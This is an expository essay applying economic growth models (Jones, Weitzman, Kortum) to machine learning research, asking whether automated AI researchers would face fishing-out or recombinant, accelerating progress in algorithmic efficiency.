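# Recombinant growth and the expanding adjacent possible in machine learning research

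## Research effort, ideas and algorithmic efficiency

Recombinant growth is the growth of knowledge by combining existing ideas into new ones. Economists use the concept to explain how invention can continue for centuries. It competes with a simpler account called fishing out, in which researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones are harder. The two accounts differ on whether each discovery uses up part of a fixed supply or adds an ingredient that others can use.

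Machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, is a good field for comparing the two accounts. Its researchers improve their methods quickly, and the AI systems they build have begun to do some of the research. If very large numbers of automated researchers joined the work, we would expect different results under each account.

### Algorithmic efficiency

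Developers can make a better AI system by using more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Developers can also change the method. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include here changes to the network's architecture and training algorithm, techniques for getting better data, small efficiency tweaks, and additions after training, such as code that lets a model use a web browser. An algorithmic improvement is any such change that gets more capability out of the same compute.

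Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, puts such changes on one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a model needs 10^24 operations to reach some test score, and a year later a new method reaches the same score with half as many, *A* has doubled. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. By this measure, the methods behind GPT-5 were about five times as efficient.

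*The Closing Window* (2026) collects published estimates of how fast *A* grows for language models, which range from 3 to 60 times a year. The range is so wide partly because researchers can't observe *A* directly. They usually infer it from the gain in capability that extra compute does not explain, and the result depends on the size of the model they study. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of known innovations at the performance level of a very small model and found a total gain of about 7.9-fold over an older type of network. An earlier estimate had put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from innovations that help only at large scale, so a figure for *A* means little without the level of capability and the amount of compute used to estimate it.

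### The Jones equation

Research effort, written *R*, is the combined input of human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute (the computing power that goes into testing research ideas). The standard link between effort and progress comes from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research sector should make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this and proposed a modified model. Economists have since applied its central equation to single technologies. For machine learning it reads:

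dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate of improvement and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of *A*, which is the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use:

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how improvement scales with the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the improvement. It is probably lower, because teams working at the same time can find the same trick. At λ = 0.75, doubling the effort produces about 1.7 times the improvement. The value may also depend on how quickly effort increases. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, expect duplication to be a problem if a field tries to double its research within a year, and to matter less if the increase is gradual.

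The exponent β describes how past progress affects present progress. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. If β is 0, constant effort sustains constant exponential growth. If β is negative, the growth rate rises even if effort stays constant.

If economists set λ to 1, they can estimate β by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the productivity of its researchers falls. Bloom and colleagues found that the transistor density of computer chips grew 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7% a year, which gives a β of 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, productivity grows far more slowly while research productivity falls about 5% a year, which gives a β of 3.4. The chip industry, often cited as the classic case of ideas getting harder to find, has the lowest β of the technologies in their study, apart from one of two estimates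 for cotton yields, which was negative. The industry had to raise its research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep its pace. Its researchers met diminishing returns quickly because they moved through so many doublings of transistor density.

The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is the returns to research. Its meaning is easiest to see on a steady path, where effort grows at a constant rate g_R and *A* grows at a constant rate too. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

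ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln A

Differentiating with respect to time turns the left side into the rate at which g_A itself changes, which on a steady path is zero. What remains is 0 = λ g_R − β g_A, and therefore

g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

So *r* is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every year, it is 1,024 times its starting level after ten years, and *A* does the following:

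| r | Growth of A each year | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 32 times the start |
| 1 | 2-fold | 1,024 times the start |
| 2 | 4-fold | about a million times the start |

All three rows depend on research effort that keeps doubling. Consider the case where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 2. If effort stops growing, *A* continues to grow, but its growth rate falls by half by the time *A* has quadrupled again. With fixed research effort and any positive β, progress slows, however high *r* is.

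### When the output of research does the research

That conclusion changes if *A* feeds back into *R*. Better algorithms make AI systems cheaper or more capable, and AI systems can work as researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *c* and effort is simply *c* times *A*. (This treats efficiency in running AI systems as if it were the same thing as efficiency in training them, which is a simplification.) Putting *cA* in place of *R* gives

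g_A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Take λ = 1 and suppose the first doubling of *A* takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and the times keep shrinking so that *A* becomes infinite in under two years. No real technology does that, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow the process eventually, but they are very unsure how far away those limits are. Some estimates of *r* for AI and related software are above 1 and others are below it.

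Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that the growth rate of *A* is higher when *A* is higher, with outside inputs such as human labour and compute held fixed. Full automation of research does not guarantee this. In the example with *r* at 0.5, AI does all the research and each doubling still takes twice as long as the last. Writers have long confused full automation with self-sustaining acceleration. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

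Acceleration does not require full automation. Let *e* be the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. In the Epoch case, *e* is 1. Under the Jones equation, acceleration requires *r* times *e* to exceed 1, so a field where humans still do much of the work and *e* is only 0.4 would need an *r* above 2.5, which is high but not impossible. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from "automatability", which means that AI could match human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory with such systems might still keep its human staff because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

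They also warn against reading too much into the condition, because the exponents may not stay constant. A field can satisfy the condition for a while, have a growth spurt, and then drop below it when work that AI cannot speed up becomes the bottleneck.

### What one exponent hides

The last few paragraphs all depend on β, which is hard to interpret because it combines two opposing effects. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the exponent on *A* as φ, equal to 1 − β, and explains that it is the net result of both. The first effect is fishing out, which he compares to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next harder. The second, which he calls standing on shoulders, is that past discoveries make present researchers more productive. An estimate of β gives the balance between these effects but not the size of either.

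Suppose β equals *f* − *s*, where *f* is the strength of exhaustion and *s* is the strength with which discoveries help later ones. Two hypothetical fields, one with *f* = 1 and *s* = 0 and the other with *f* = 5 and *s* = 4, both have a β of 1. If λ is also 1, both have an *r* of 1, and their histories look identical on a steady path. Now suppose *s* becomes a tenth stronger, perhaps because a new kind of researcher is better at putting old results to new use. The first field is unchanged, but in the second *s* rises to 4.4, β falls to 0.6 and *r* rises to about 1.7, well past the threshold for acceleration under full automation. If *s* instead fell by a tenth, the second field's *r* would drop to about 0.7. Fields of the second kind are much more sensitive to such changes, but the two kinds cannot be distinguished by their historical β.

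The evidence on the wider economy has the same gap. Bloom and colleagues considered the possibility that research gets harder within every product line, but that new lines, from steam power to semiconductors to gene editing, sustain research productivity across the economy. They found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so new lines did not stop the decline. This is a strong result about the net effect, and a reason to be cautious about the claim that new ideas always replenish the old. But it doesn't show how much steeper the decline would have been without the new lines.

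The balance also seems to change over time. Research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later, a pattern that a constant β cannot represent.

Even the net figure is often uncertain. Erdil and colleagues report that it is frequently impossible to find a measure of research input that explains the data significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Few people believe that assumption, and the usual problem is that nobody knows which inputs to count. An advance in chess software, for example, may owe something to people who program other games or to faster computers for running tests.

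### Fishing out and recombination

Fishing out is the tendency of discoveries to become harder because researchers have already made the easier ones. In the pure version of this idea, the pool of possible improvements is fixed from the start. Some are large and obvious, most are small or obscure, and researchers find the large, obvious ones first.

Recombination draws on a growing pool of existing ideas. Its central term is the *adjacent possible*, the set of things one step away from what already exists, which changes with every step taken. For example, nobody could look for a quicker way to train Transformers, the network design behind modern language models, until somebody had built a Transformer. Afterwards, that improvement and many other modifications were one step away. Recombination is one reason why earlier research might make later research more productive, though there are others,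 such as better instruments.

Jones repeats a calculation from the literature on ideas to show how large such a pool can get. Twenty objects, which might be steps in making a chip, can be arranged in more than 10^18 orders, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. In the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, the supply of combinations eventually exceeds the capacity to develop them by so much that only the capacity matters. One objection is that most combinations are worthless, and George Akerlof, another economist, is said to have asked how many of them are like chicken ice cream. A growing pool therefore helps only if enough of the new combinations are good.

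The record of *A* is not enough to tell which picture fits machine learning. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer. That switch would appear as one very large step in *A* whether the Transformer was the biggest idea in a fixed stock or a discovery that made many others possible.

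Fishing out and recombination lead to different outcomes when research effort rises very sharply, as it would with automated researchers. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. If fishing out dominates, such a workforce would quickly find the improvements that human researchers would have reached later. *A* would jump and then grow more slowly, because the extra researchers would use up the available ideas sooner without adding new ones. If recombination dominates, the same workforce would also create more ideas worth trying. Progress could then continue, limited by processing capacity, which is the number of candidate ideas a field can develop and test in a given period. That capacity depends heavily on compute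 for experiments, which adding AI researchers does not by itself increase.

Both pictures allow for an early speed-up, so observing one would be weak evidence for either. Better evidence would be whether the yield per unit of effort holds up afterwards, and whether the improvements that work depend on recent discoveries or could have been tried years before.

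## Weitzman's model: more combinations than anyone can test

An agricultural research station breeds better crops by cross-pollinating the varieties it already has, and a successful cross can become a parent in turn. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, used this process as a model for research in general. Growth economists usually assume an equation for how effort produces knowledge, and Weitzman wanted to derive one from the way researchers reuse old ideas. His main conclusion was that potential ideas are abundant, and that people's ability to turn them into something usable ultimately limits growth.

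His industrial example is Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found one that worked. The bulb then became an ingredient for other inventions, such as desk lamps and headlights.

### One round of research

The model starts with a stock of useful ideas. Weitzman writes their number as *A*, but *N* avoids confusion with algorithmic efficiency. From *N* ideas researchers can form N(N − 1)/2 different pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 100 ideas give 4,950. They have already tried the pairs that were possible a period earlier. The number of new pairs, *H*, is therefore

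H(t) = C(N(t)) − C(N(t−1)), where C(N) = N(N − 1)/2

Every new pair contains at least one idea from the latest round of discoveries.

A pair is only a candidate, and researchers have to spend money to find out whether it is any good. The economy puts a fixed share *s* of its output *Y* into this work, and each new pair gets an equal part of the budget, sY/H. The probability that a pair succeeds, π, depends on that amount. In the statement of the model that Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give, π is zero without any spending and rises with it, but each extra dollar adds no more than the one before. The number of new ideas is the number of pairs times the probability of success:

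N(t+1) − N(t) = H · π(sY/H)

The successes join the stock of ideas and make labour more productive, which raises output and with it the next research budget. The next round therefore starts with more ideas, more money and many more possible pairs.

*On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) describes the equation as a production function with two inputs, pairs and resources. Doubling both doubles the output of new ideas. Doubling only the resources gives less than double, because researchers spend the extra on the same pairs. Doubling only the pairs also gives less than double, because each pair then gets half the resources.

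### Ten ideas and a thousand tests

A simplified example shows how the scarce input changes over time. It starts with 10 ideas. Every test costs the same, 10% of tested pairs succeed, and researchers can run at most 1,000 tests in a period. Untested pairs wait for a later period. The fractions in the table are averages.

| Period | Ideas at start | Untested pairs | Tests run | New ideas | Growth of the stock |
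|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 14.5 | 53 | 53 | 5.3 | 36% |
| 3 | 19.8 | 88 | 88 | 8.8 | 44% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 208 | 208 | 20.8 | 73% |
| 5 | 49.4 | 803 | 803 | 80.3 | 162% |
| 6 | 129.7 | 7,151 | 1,000 | 100 | 77% |
| 7 | 229.7 | 24,072 | 1,000 | 100 | 44% |
| 8 | 329.7 | 50,994 | 1,000 | 100 | 30% |

For the first five periods, researchers test every pair, and the supply of pairs is the only limit. The growth rate dips once, because the first period includes a backlog of 45 pairs, and then climbs steeply. Weitzman proved that the growth rate rises when the process is unconstrained, and he remarked in passing that a long period of slow growth followed by explosive growth fits the history of innovation quite well.

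In period 6 there are seven times as many pairs as researchers can test. From then on they add 100 ideas a period, so the stock grows linearly and its growth rate falls. It takes almost 100 more periods to reach 10,000 ideas. Without the cap on testing, the stock would have passed 35,000 by the start of period 8.

A larger capacity delays this point only slightly. With 10,000 tests a period, the limit binds in period 7, and with a million it binds in period 8. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a version that starts with 100 ideas, where 1% of pairs are viable and each test costs $1 million. The number of pairs to investigate jumps from 1.6 million in one period to 153 million in the next. The entire 2020 output of the United States, $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests a year.

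The linear growth in the table depends on capacity staying fixed. Suppose instead that capacity grows in proportion to the stock after period 6, because useful ideas raise income and income pays for tests. Researchers then run about 7.7 tests per existing idea each period. At a 10% success rate, the stock grows by 77% each period. Growth is exponential, but its rate no longer rises. The backlog still grows faster than the stock, since the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the stock.

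### The long-run growth rate

Weitzman's general result works in the same way. As pairs multiply faster than output, the spending on each pair, sY/H, shrinks towards zero. For very small amounts the curve π is almost a straight line with slope π′(0), so

H · π(sY/H) ≈ H · π′(0) · sY/H = π′(0) · sY

The number of pairs cancels, so the flow of new ideas now depends only on the research budget and π′(0), the number of successes a unit of money buys when candidates are plentiful. In the worked example, the corresponding figure is 0.1 successes per test, or ten tests per idea.

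To get a growth rate, we need the rest of the economy. Output is Y = F(K, NL), where *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour, which ideas make more productive. Doubling both inputs of *F* doubles output. A share s_K of output goes into new capital. On a steady path *N* and *K* grow at the same rate *g*, which means that gN = sπ′(0)Y and gK = s_K·Y. Substituting for *K* and *N* in the production function gives

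Y = F(s_K·Y/g, sLπ′(0)·Y/g) = (Y/g) · F(s_K, sLπ′(0))

and therefore

g = F(s_K, sLπ′(0))

According to Tsur and Zemel, the long-run growth rate in Weitzman's model depends on the shares of output that go into capital and research, the size of the labour force, the production technology and the yield of research spending, π′(0). With a standard production function in which capital's share of income is one third, doubling either the research share or the yield raises the growth rate by 59%, and doubling the shares going to both capital and research doubles it.

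Neither the initial number of ideas nor the way researchers combine them affects the rate *g*. If they combined ideas in threes, the number of candidates would explode much sooner, but *g* would be the same.

Doubling the labour force also raises growth by 59% in this example. This is a weakness, because it resembles the prediction that larger research sectors produce faster growth, which Jones rejected in 1995.

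More combinations do help earlier on, when they let researchers spread their money over more candidates. In Tsur and Zemel's version, the expected cost of a useful idea falls as the stock grows, towards a floor of 1/π′(0). How quickly it falls depends on π. If spending an amount *x* on a pair gives a success probability of x/(1 + x), an idea costs about 12% more than the floor when the stock is 10 and only 1% more when it is 100.

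### When combining gets harder or easier

The derivation assumes that π does not change over time, so the price of a success eventually settles at a constant. Weitzman also considered cases where the price does not settle. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives two reasons why the price might change. Ideas that are themselves large hierarchies of older ideas could be harder to combine, or inventions such as AI could help people find viable combinations.

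If the cost of one success is proportional to N^c and the research budget is proportional to *N*, the growth rate of the stock is proportional to N^(−c). As ideas accumulate, this rate falls if *c* is positive, stays constant if *c* is zero and rises if *c* is negative.

These cases correspond to values of *r* in the Jones equation, if the stock of ideas replaces *A* and the budget replaces research effort. Then λ is 1, β is 1 + c and *r* is 1/(1 + c). Weitzman's steady growth is the borderline case, with *r* exactly 1. A small but persistent change in the cost of combining ideas would move the economy away from this case, so the steady growth comes largely from the assumption about cost.

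Weitzman himself reached similar conclusions, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Growth can halt if combining ideas gets progressively harder and ideas are important enough for progress, and it can become infinite if combining them gets easier. He could not say which of these conditions hold.

Even with a constant cost, abundant combinations do not guarantee growth. Tsur and Zemel replaced Weitzman's fixed research share with one that society chooses to maximise its welfare over time. Sustained growth then requires that the long-run return on capital exceed the rate at which people discount the future, and that the economy start with enough capital for the ideas it has. An economy that fails either condition eventually stops doing research and stagnates, however many pairs remain untested. In an economy that meets both, research spending settles at a constant share in the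 long run, as Weitzman assumed. Before then, the best policy can be to spend nothing on research for a while, or to spend everything on it.

### Chicken ice cream and other objections

Akerlof's question about chicken ice cream, which Jones passes on as a reply to one such count of combinations, is a serious challenge to the first stage of the model. Let *p* be the fraction of pairs that succeed. A new idea can pair with each of the *N* existing ones, so it leads to about p × N further ideas, which is about one at the start of the worked example. If *p* were 1% instead of 10%, the first 45 pairs would yield less than half an idea on average, later pairs would add very little, and the process would stop at about 10.5 ideas. Explosive growth needs a stock of roughly 1/p ideas. If only one pair in a million works, a field would need about a million ideas from other sources before recombination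 took off.

Above that threshold there is a good reply to Akerlof. As long as *p* stays constant, the number of good pairs grows with the square of the stock, so even if *p* is tiny, there are eventually more good pairs than anyone can develop. But a low *p* still means that each success takes many tests. A field that can run 1,000 tests gets 100 ideas from them if *p* is 10% and only 10 if *p* is 1%. So bad combinations remain a problem even when good ones are plentiful, because researchers have to use tests to tell them apart.

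Researchers don't choose which pairs to test at random. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If he was right, the pairs people test succeed much more often than pairs chosen at random would. But sorting takes work, and it may not keep up with the growing number of combinations. The same essay describes a 2018 model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers get worse at searching the set of combinations as it grows, and progress slows but never stops.

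A second objection, from Jones (2022) in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, is that combinatorics plays essentially no formal role in Weitzman's growth rate. He is right, since *H* cancels. In Weitzman's defence, this cancellation expresses his thesis about processing capacity mathematically, and the combinatorics justifies ignoring the supply of candidates, which an economist would otherwise have to assume never runs low.

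Still, the objection matters for testing the theory. A model could assume that new ideas are proportional to research spending, leave out combinations, and predict the same long-run growth. A long record of steady growth is therefore not evidence for recombination. Weitzman also treats all useful ideas as equally useful. Jones's alternative model lets ideas differ in quality, which gives combinations a role in the growth rate.

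In a paper on recombination in drug discovery, Songyuan Teng of Yale asks whether recombining old ideas crowds out fundamentally novel ones. The basic model can't be used to answer this, because in it new ideas come only from combining old ones.

### Techniques, recipes and training runs

Weitzman wrote about whole economies, but his variables have fairly natural counterparts in machine learning research.

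| In the model | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Useful idea | A technique that improves training, such as a better rule for adjusting a network's weights |
| New pair | A training recipe that combines techniques nobody has used together |
| Test | Training runs that compare the new recipe with the old one |
| Success | The new recipe reaches the same result with less compute |
| Research budget | Experiment compute and the time of researchers |

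Weitzman's pairs correspond only loosely to machine learning recipes, which can contain dozens of techniques. With 266 techniques, there are 35,245 possible pairs, but about as many combinations of any size as there are atoms in the observable universe. The larger count hardly affects the model's long-run result, because even the pairs eventually become too numerous to test. Testing is also more complicated than in the model, because researchers can put several new techniques into one run. This saves compute, but if the result is bad, they may not know which technique caused it.

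The cost of a test also varies. A small run can lead researchers to reject a technique that would have worked in a large model, such as one of the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found. If researchers need larger runs as frontier models grow, the cost per success could rise over time, as it does when *c* is positive. But as algorithms become more efficient, researchers who keep testing at the same level of capability could run more tests on the same computers.

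Ideas in machine learning can also lose their value, whereas the stock of ideas in Weitzman's model never shrinks. When developers moved from LSTM networks to Transformers, techniques specific to LSTMs lost most of their use. Such a discovery removes some ideas from the stock while adding others, so the number of promising combinations could fall for a time.

The step from the number of ideas to algorithmic efficiency is perhaps the loosest part of the mapping. Suppose *A* is proportional to N^σ. If every new idea takes the same resources, *r* equals σ. Alternatively, each new technique might cut the required compute by a similar percentage. Linear growth in ideas, as in the worked example, would then make *A* grow exponentially. If each of 100 new ideas per period raises *A* by 1%, *A* grows 2.7-fold every period with no increase in capacity. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a large share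 of real gains to the switch to Transformers, which suggests that those gains are much less even. But a field that adds ideas at a constant rate is not necessarily slowing down in terms of *A*.

With these caveats, the model suggests which kinds of AI labour would matter most. AI systems that only propose new combinations would add to the long queue of untested combinations. Systems that write experiment code and analyse results would reduce the time researchers spend on each test, but running the tests would still require compute.

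Systems that were better at choosing which recipes to try would produce more ideas from the same number of tests. If they doubled the success rate in the worked example to 20%, researchers would get 200 ideas from their 1,000 tests, the same gain as from twice the computers. But better selection could raise the number of ideas at most tenfold, to 1,000 a period, when every test succeeds. After that, the field could go faster only by running more tests.

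## How quickly good combinations run out

In Weitzman's model, a combination either works or fails, and every success is worth the same. Real improvements vary widely in value, and people usually use only the best method they have for a given job, so a new method that works but is worse than the current one adds nothing. Other economists have therefore asked how much the best method improves as researchers try more methods.

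### Keeping the best draw

They model research as a series of draws from a probability distribution. Each draw is a possible method with some value, such as its productivity. Researchers learn the value and keep the method only if it beats the best so far. In the simplest version, the distribution never changes and the draws are independent.

After *D* draws, the chance that the latest one is the best is 1/D, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. A field that makes the same number of draws every year therefore sets records less and less often. It can expect about 7.5 records in its first 1,000 draws and only about 7 more in the next 999,000. These numbers are the same for every continuous distribution.

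How much each record adds depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds *x*, and let *Z* be the best of *D* draws. Jones proves that, as *D* grows, the product D · F̄(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. Roughly, then,

F̄(Z) ≈ 1/D

The best of 1,000 draws is close to the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds.

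### Kortum's heavy tail

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this kind of search to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades in which US research employment rose sixfold. If a patent is a new record, the number of patents per year is proportional to the growth rate of *D*. A constant flow of patents then requires the number of draws to grow exponentially, and so requires a growing number of researchers.

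For a constant flow of patents to produce steady exponential growth, the average patent has to be the same percentage improvement every year. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the theory, shows that only the Pareto distribution has the required property. Its tail is F̄(x) = x^(−α), where a higher α means that high values are rarer. Setting this equal to 1/D gives

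Z ≈ D^(1/α)

so the best method improves at 1/α times the growth rate of draws.

This gives the β in the Jones equation a concrete meaning. Suppose each unit of research effort makes one draw, so that dD/dt = R. Differentiating *Z* and substituting for *D* gives

dZ/dt = (1/α) · R · Z^(1−α)

This is the Jones equation with λ equal to 1 and β equal to α, so *r* is 1/α. For *r* to exceed 1, α would have to be below 1, which would make the tail so heavy that the average draw had infinite value. Kortum excludes this case by assumption. He reports that econometric estimates of 1/α for the economy are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, doubling productivity takes 1,024 times as many draws.

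Kortum's model includes fishing out, where past discoveries make new ones harder to find, but no spillovers that make them easier. He left spillovers out to keep the model simple, and suggested that a later version could let discoveries change the distribution from which new ideas are drawn.

### Jones's thin tail

Jones is uncomfortable that this theory has to assume a Pareto distribution, which economists in other fields usually derive from some underlying process, and that it leaves out combinations.

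Without the Pareto assumption, exponential growth seems to fail. If the tail is exponential with a mean of 1, then F̄(x) = e^(−x) and Z ≈ ln D, so each extra unit of value requires about 2.7 times as many draws in total. Even if draws grow exponentially, the best method improves by only the same amount each year, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Jones restores steady growth by making each draw a recipe. A recipe can include or leave out each of *n* ingredients, so there are 2^n recipes. If researchers evaluate them all, the best has a value of about

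Z ≈ ln(2^n) = 0.69n

With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the best is worth about 14. With 40 ingredients there are about 1.1 trillion, and the best is worth about 28. Doubling the best value takes a million times as many recipes but only twice as many ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows 5% a year, so does the best value.

Once researchers have tested every recipe made from 40 ingredients, fishing out has reduced the chance that any particular new recipe beats the best to about one in a trillion. But through recombination, a 41st ingredient can go into every existing recipe, which creates another 1.1 trillion. Since the new recipes are as numerous as the old ones, there is an even chance that the best recipe overall is a new one, just as there was with the 21st ingredient. On average, each new ingredient raises the best value by 0.69, however many came before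 it.

The distribution never shifts in this model, yet discoveries still have to come in a certain order. Jones's example is the smartphone, which nobody could have invented before the telephone and the semiconductor, because it uses them as ingredients. His equations don't track which recipes become ingredients, however. The number of ingredients simply grows with research effort:

dn/dt = a · R^λ · n^φ

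Here *a* is a constant, and φ, which must be below 1, describes whether earlier ingredients make the next one easier or harder to add. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year. The exponential tail then gives an *r* of exactly 1, so the growth rate would still fall if the number of researchers stayed constant. Jones gets steady growth because the population keeps growing, and the number of researchers grows with it.

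### Explosion, steady growth or a halt

Other tails give very different results. The table shows the approximate value of the best recipe, calculated as the level that one recipe in 2^n exceeds. The units differ between rows, so only the change along each row is meaningful.

| Distribution of recipe values | 20 ingredients | 40 ingredients | 80 ingredients | Growth of the best value if ingredients grow exponentially |
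|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 10 | 4 | 16 | 256 | Explosive |
| Lognormal | 117 | 1,150 | 27,400 | Explosive |
| Exponential | 14 | 28 | 55 | Steady, at the same rate as ingredients |
| Normal | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.2 | Steady, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Gompertz | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | Slows towards zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 10 | Almost 10 | Almost 10 | Almost 10 | Halts |

Kortum's heavy-tailed distribution gives steady growth when the number of draws grows exponentially, but explosive growth when it grows combinatorially, even with α = 10, where high values are rare enough to make ordinary search very slow. At the other extreme, the uniform distribution has a maximum, and with 20 ingredients the best recipe is already within a millionth of it. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has no maximum, but high values become rare so quickly that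 even combinatorial search produces only linear gains.

Steady growth therefore requires the thickness of the tail to fall within a certain range. Jones derives the exact condition, and several common distributions satisfy it, including the normal, exponential, gamma and logistic. His assumption is therefore less restrictive than Kortum's, but it is still an assumption about recipes that nobody has tried.

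The outcome can also depend on whether we measure a value or its logarithm. If the logarithm is normally distributed, the value itself is lognormal, and growth that would have been steady becomes explosive. Machine learning techniques often cut the required compute by some percentage, so it is natural to measure recipes by the logarithm of *A*. An exponential tail in that logarithm is a Pareto tail in *A*. It is hard to tell from past results which description is right, because they differ mostly for recipes better than any researchers have found.

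A maximum may also have little effect for a long time. If an exponential tail with a mean of 1 were cut off at 1,000, growth would look almost the same as it would without the cutoff until the field had about 1,400 ingredients.

### A trillion free tests

Jones's result depends on researchers learning the value of every recipe, but there are soon more recipes than they could plausibly test. If the number of ingredients grows 5% a year, a field with 40 ingredients adds two in a year, which multiplies the number of recipes by four. A field with 400 ingredients adds 20, which multiplies the number of recipes by about a million.

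If the number of tests is limited, as it is in Weitzman's model, a thin tail makes growth hard to sustain. A field that tests 1,000 recipes a year with an exponential tail reaches a best value of about 9 after ten years, 11.5 after a century and 14 after a millennium. Even if testing capacity grew exponentially, the best value would rise only linearly, which is too slow for steady growth. Steady growth in Jones's model requires the logarithm of the number of evaluated recipes to grow exponentially.

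He offers several replies. One is that bad recipes may take almost no time to reject, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. The number of record-breaking recipes grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher would need to study only a constant number of recipes seriously. He also notes that research teams have grown and that patents combine more technologies than before, which may mean evaluation is getting harder. He could represent this with a negative φ, which would slow growth without stopping it.

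The chess analogy describes research reasonably well, but it fits badly with the assumption that recipe values are independent. A grandmaster can dismiss a move because similar moves have failed in similar positions. If a recipe's value were independent of the values of similar recipes, nobody could reject it without testing it.

In real technologies, similar recipes tend to have similar values. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, describes how medicinal chemists keep a molecule's core fixed and swap the functional groups attached to it. These groups are small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. Chemists use the known effects of these swaps to predict which other versions will be active.

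Such correlation makes searching easier but also makes many recipes near-duplicates. Jones leaves a full treatment to later work but points out that if the correlation fades quickly, a block of similar recipes can count as one draw. The effect on growth depends on how the number of blocks increases with the number of ingredients, n. If it grows as 2^(n/2), 40 ingredients give 2^20 distinct blocks instead of 2^40 distinct recipes, and the best value is half as high but grows at the same rate.

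In an extreme case, each ingredient adds the same amount to every recipe. Researchers could then test 20 ingredients one at a time, instead of a million recipes, and combine all the ones that help. The best value would still rise in proportion to *n*, as long as new ingredients were as good on average as old ones. But the growing number of combinations would no longer contribute anything, so growth would depend on the supply of good ingredients.

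Limits on the size of a recipe are a more serious difficulty. The drugs in Teng's data contain about five functional groups on average, and chemists avoid molecules with too many. There are about 10 trillion ways to choose five of the 1,044 groups in the data, far fewer than the 2^1044 combinations of any size. Doubling the number of groups would multiply the choices by about 32. With an exponential tail, the best value would then rise by only about 12%, whereas in Jones's model it would double. The limit may be less severe for machine learning recipes, which are often longer, but any fixed maximum size eventually has the same effect.

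### Do record-breaking ideas become more common?

In Kortum's model, the number of valuable new ideas stays constant while research effort grows. In Jones's, it rises as researchers add ingredients faster, because each new ingredient yields 0.69 record-breaking recipes on average.

Kortum noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, the number had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which did not happen.

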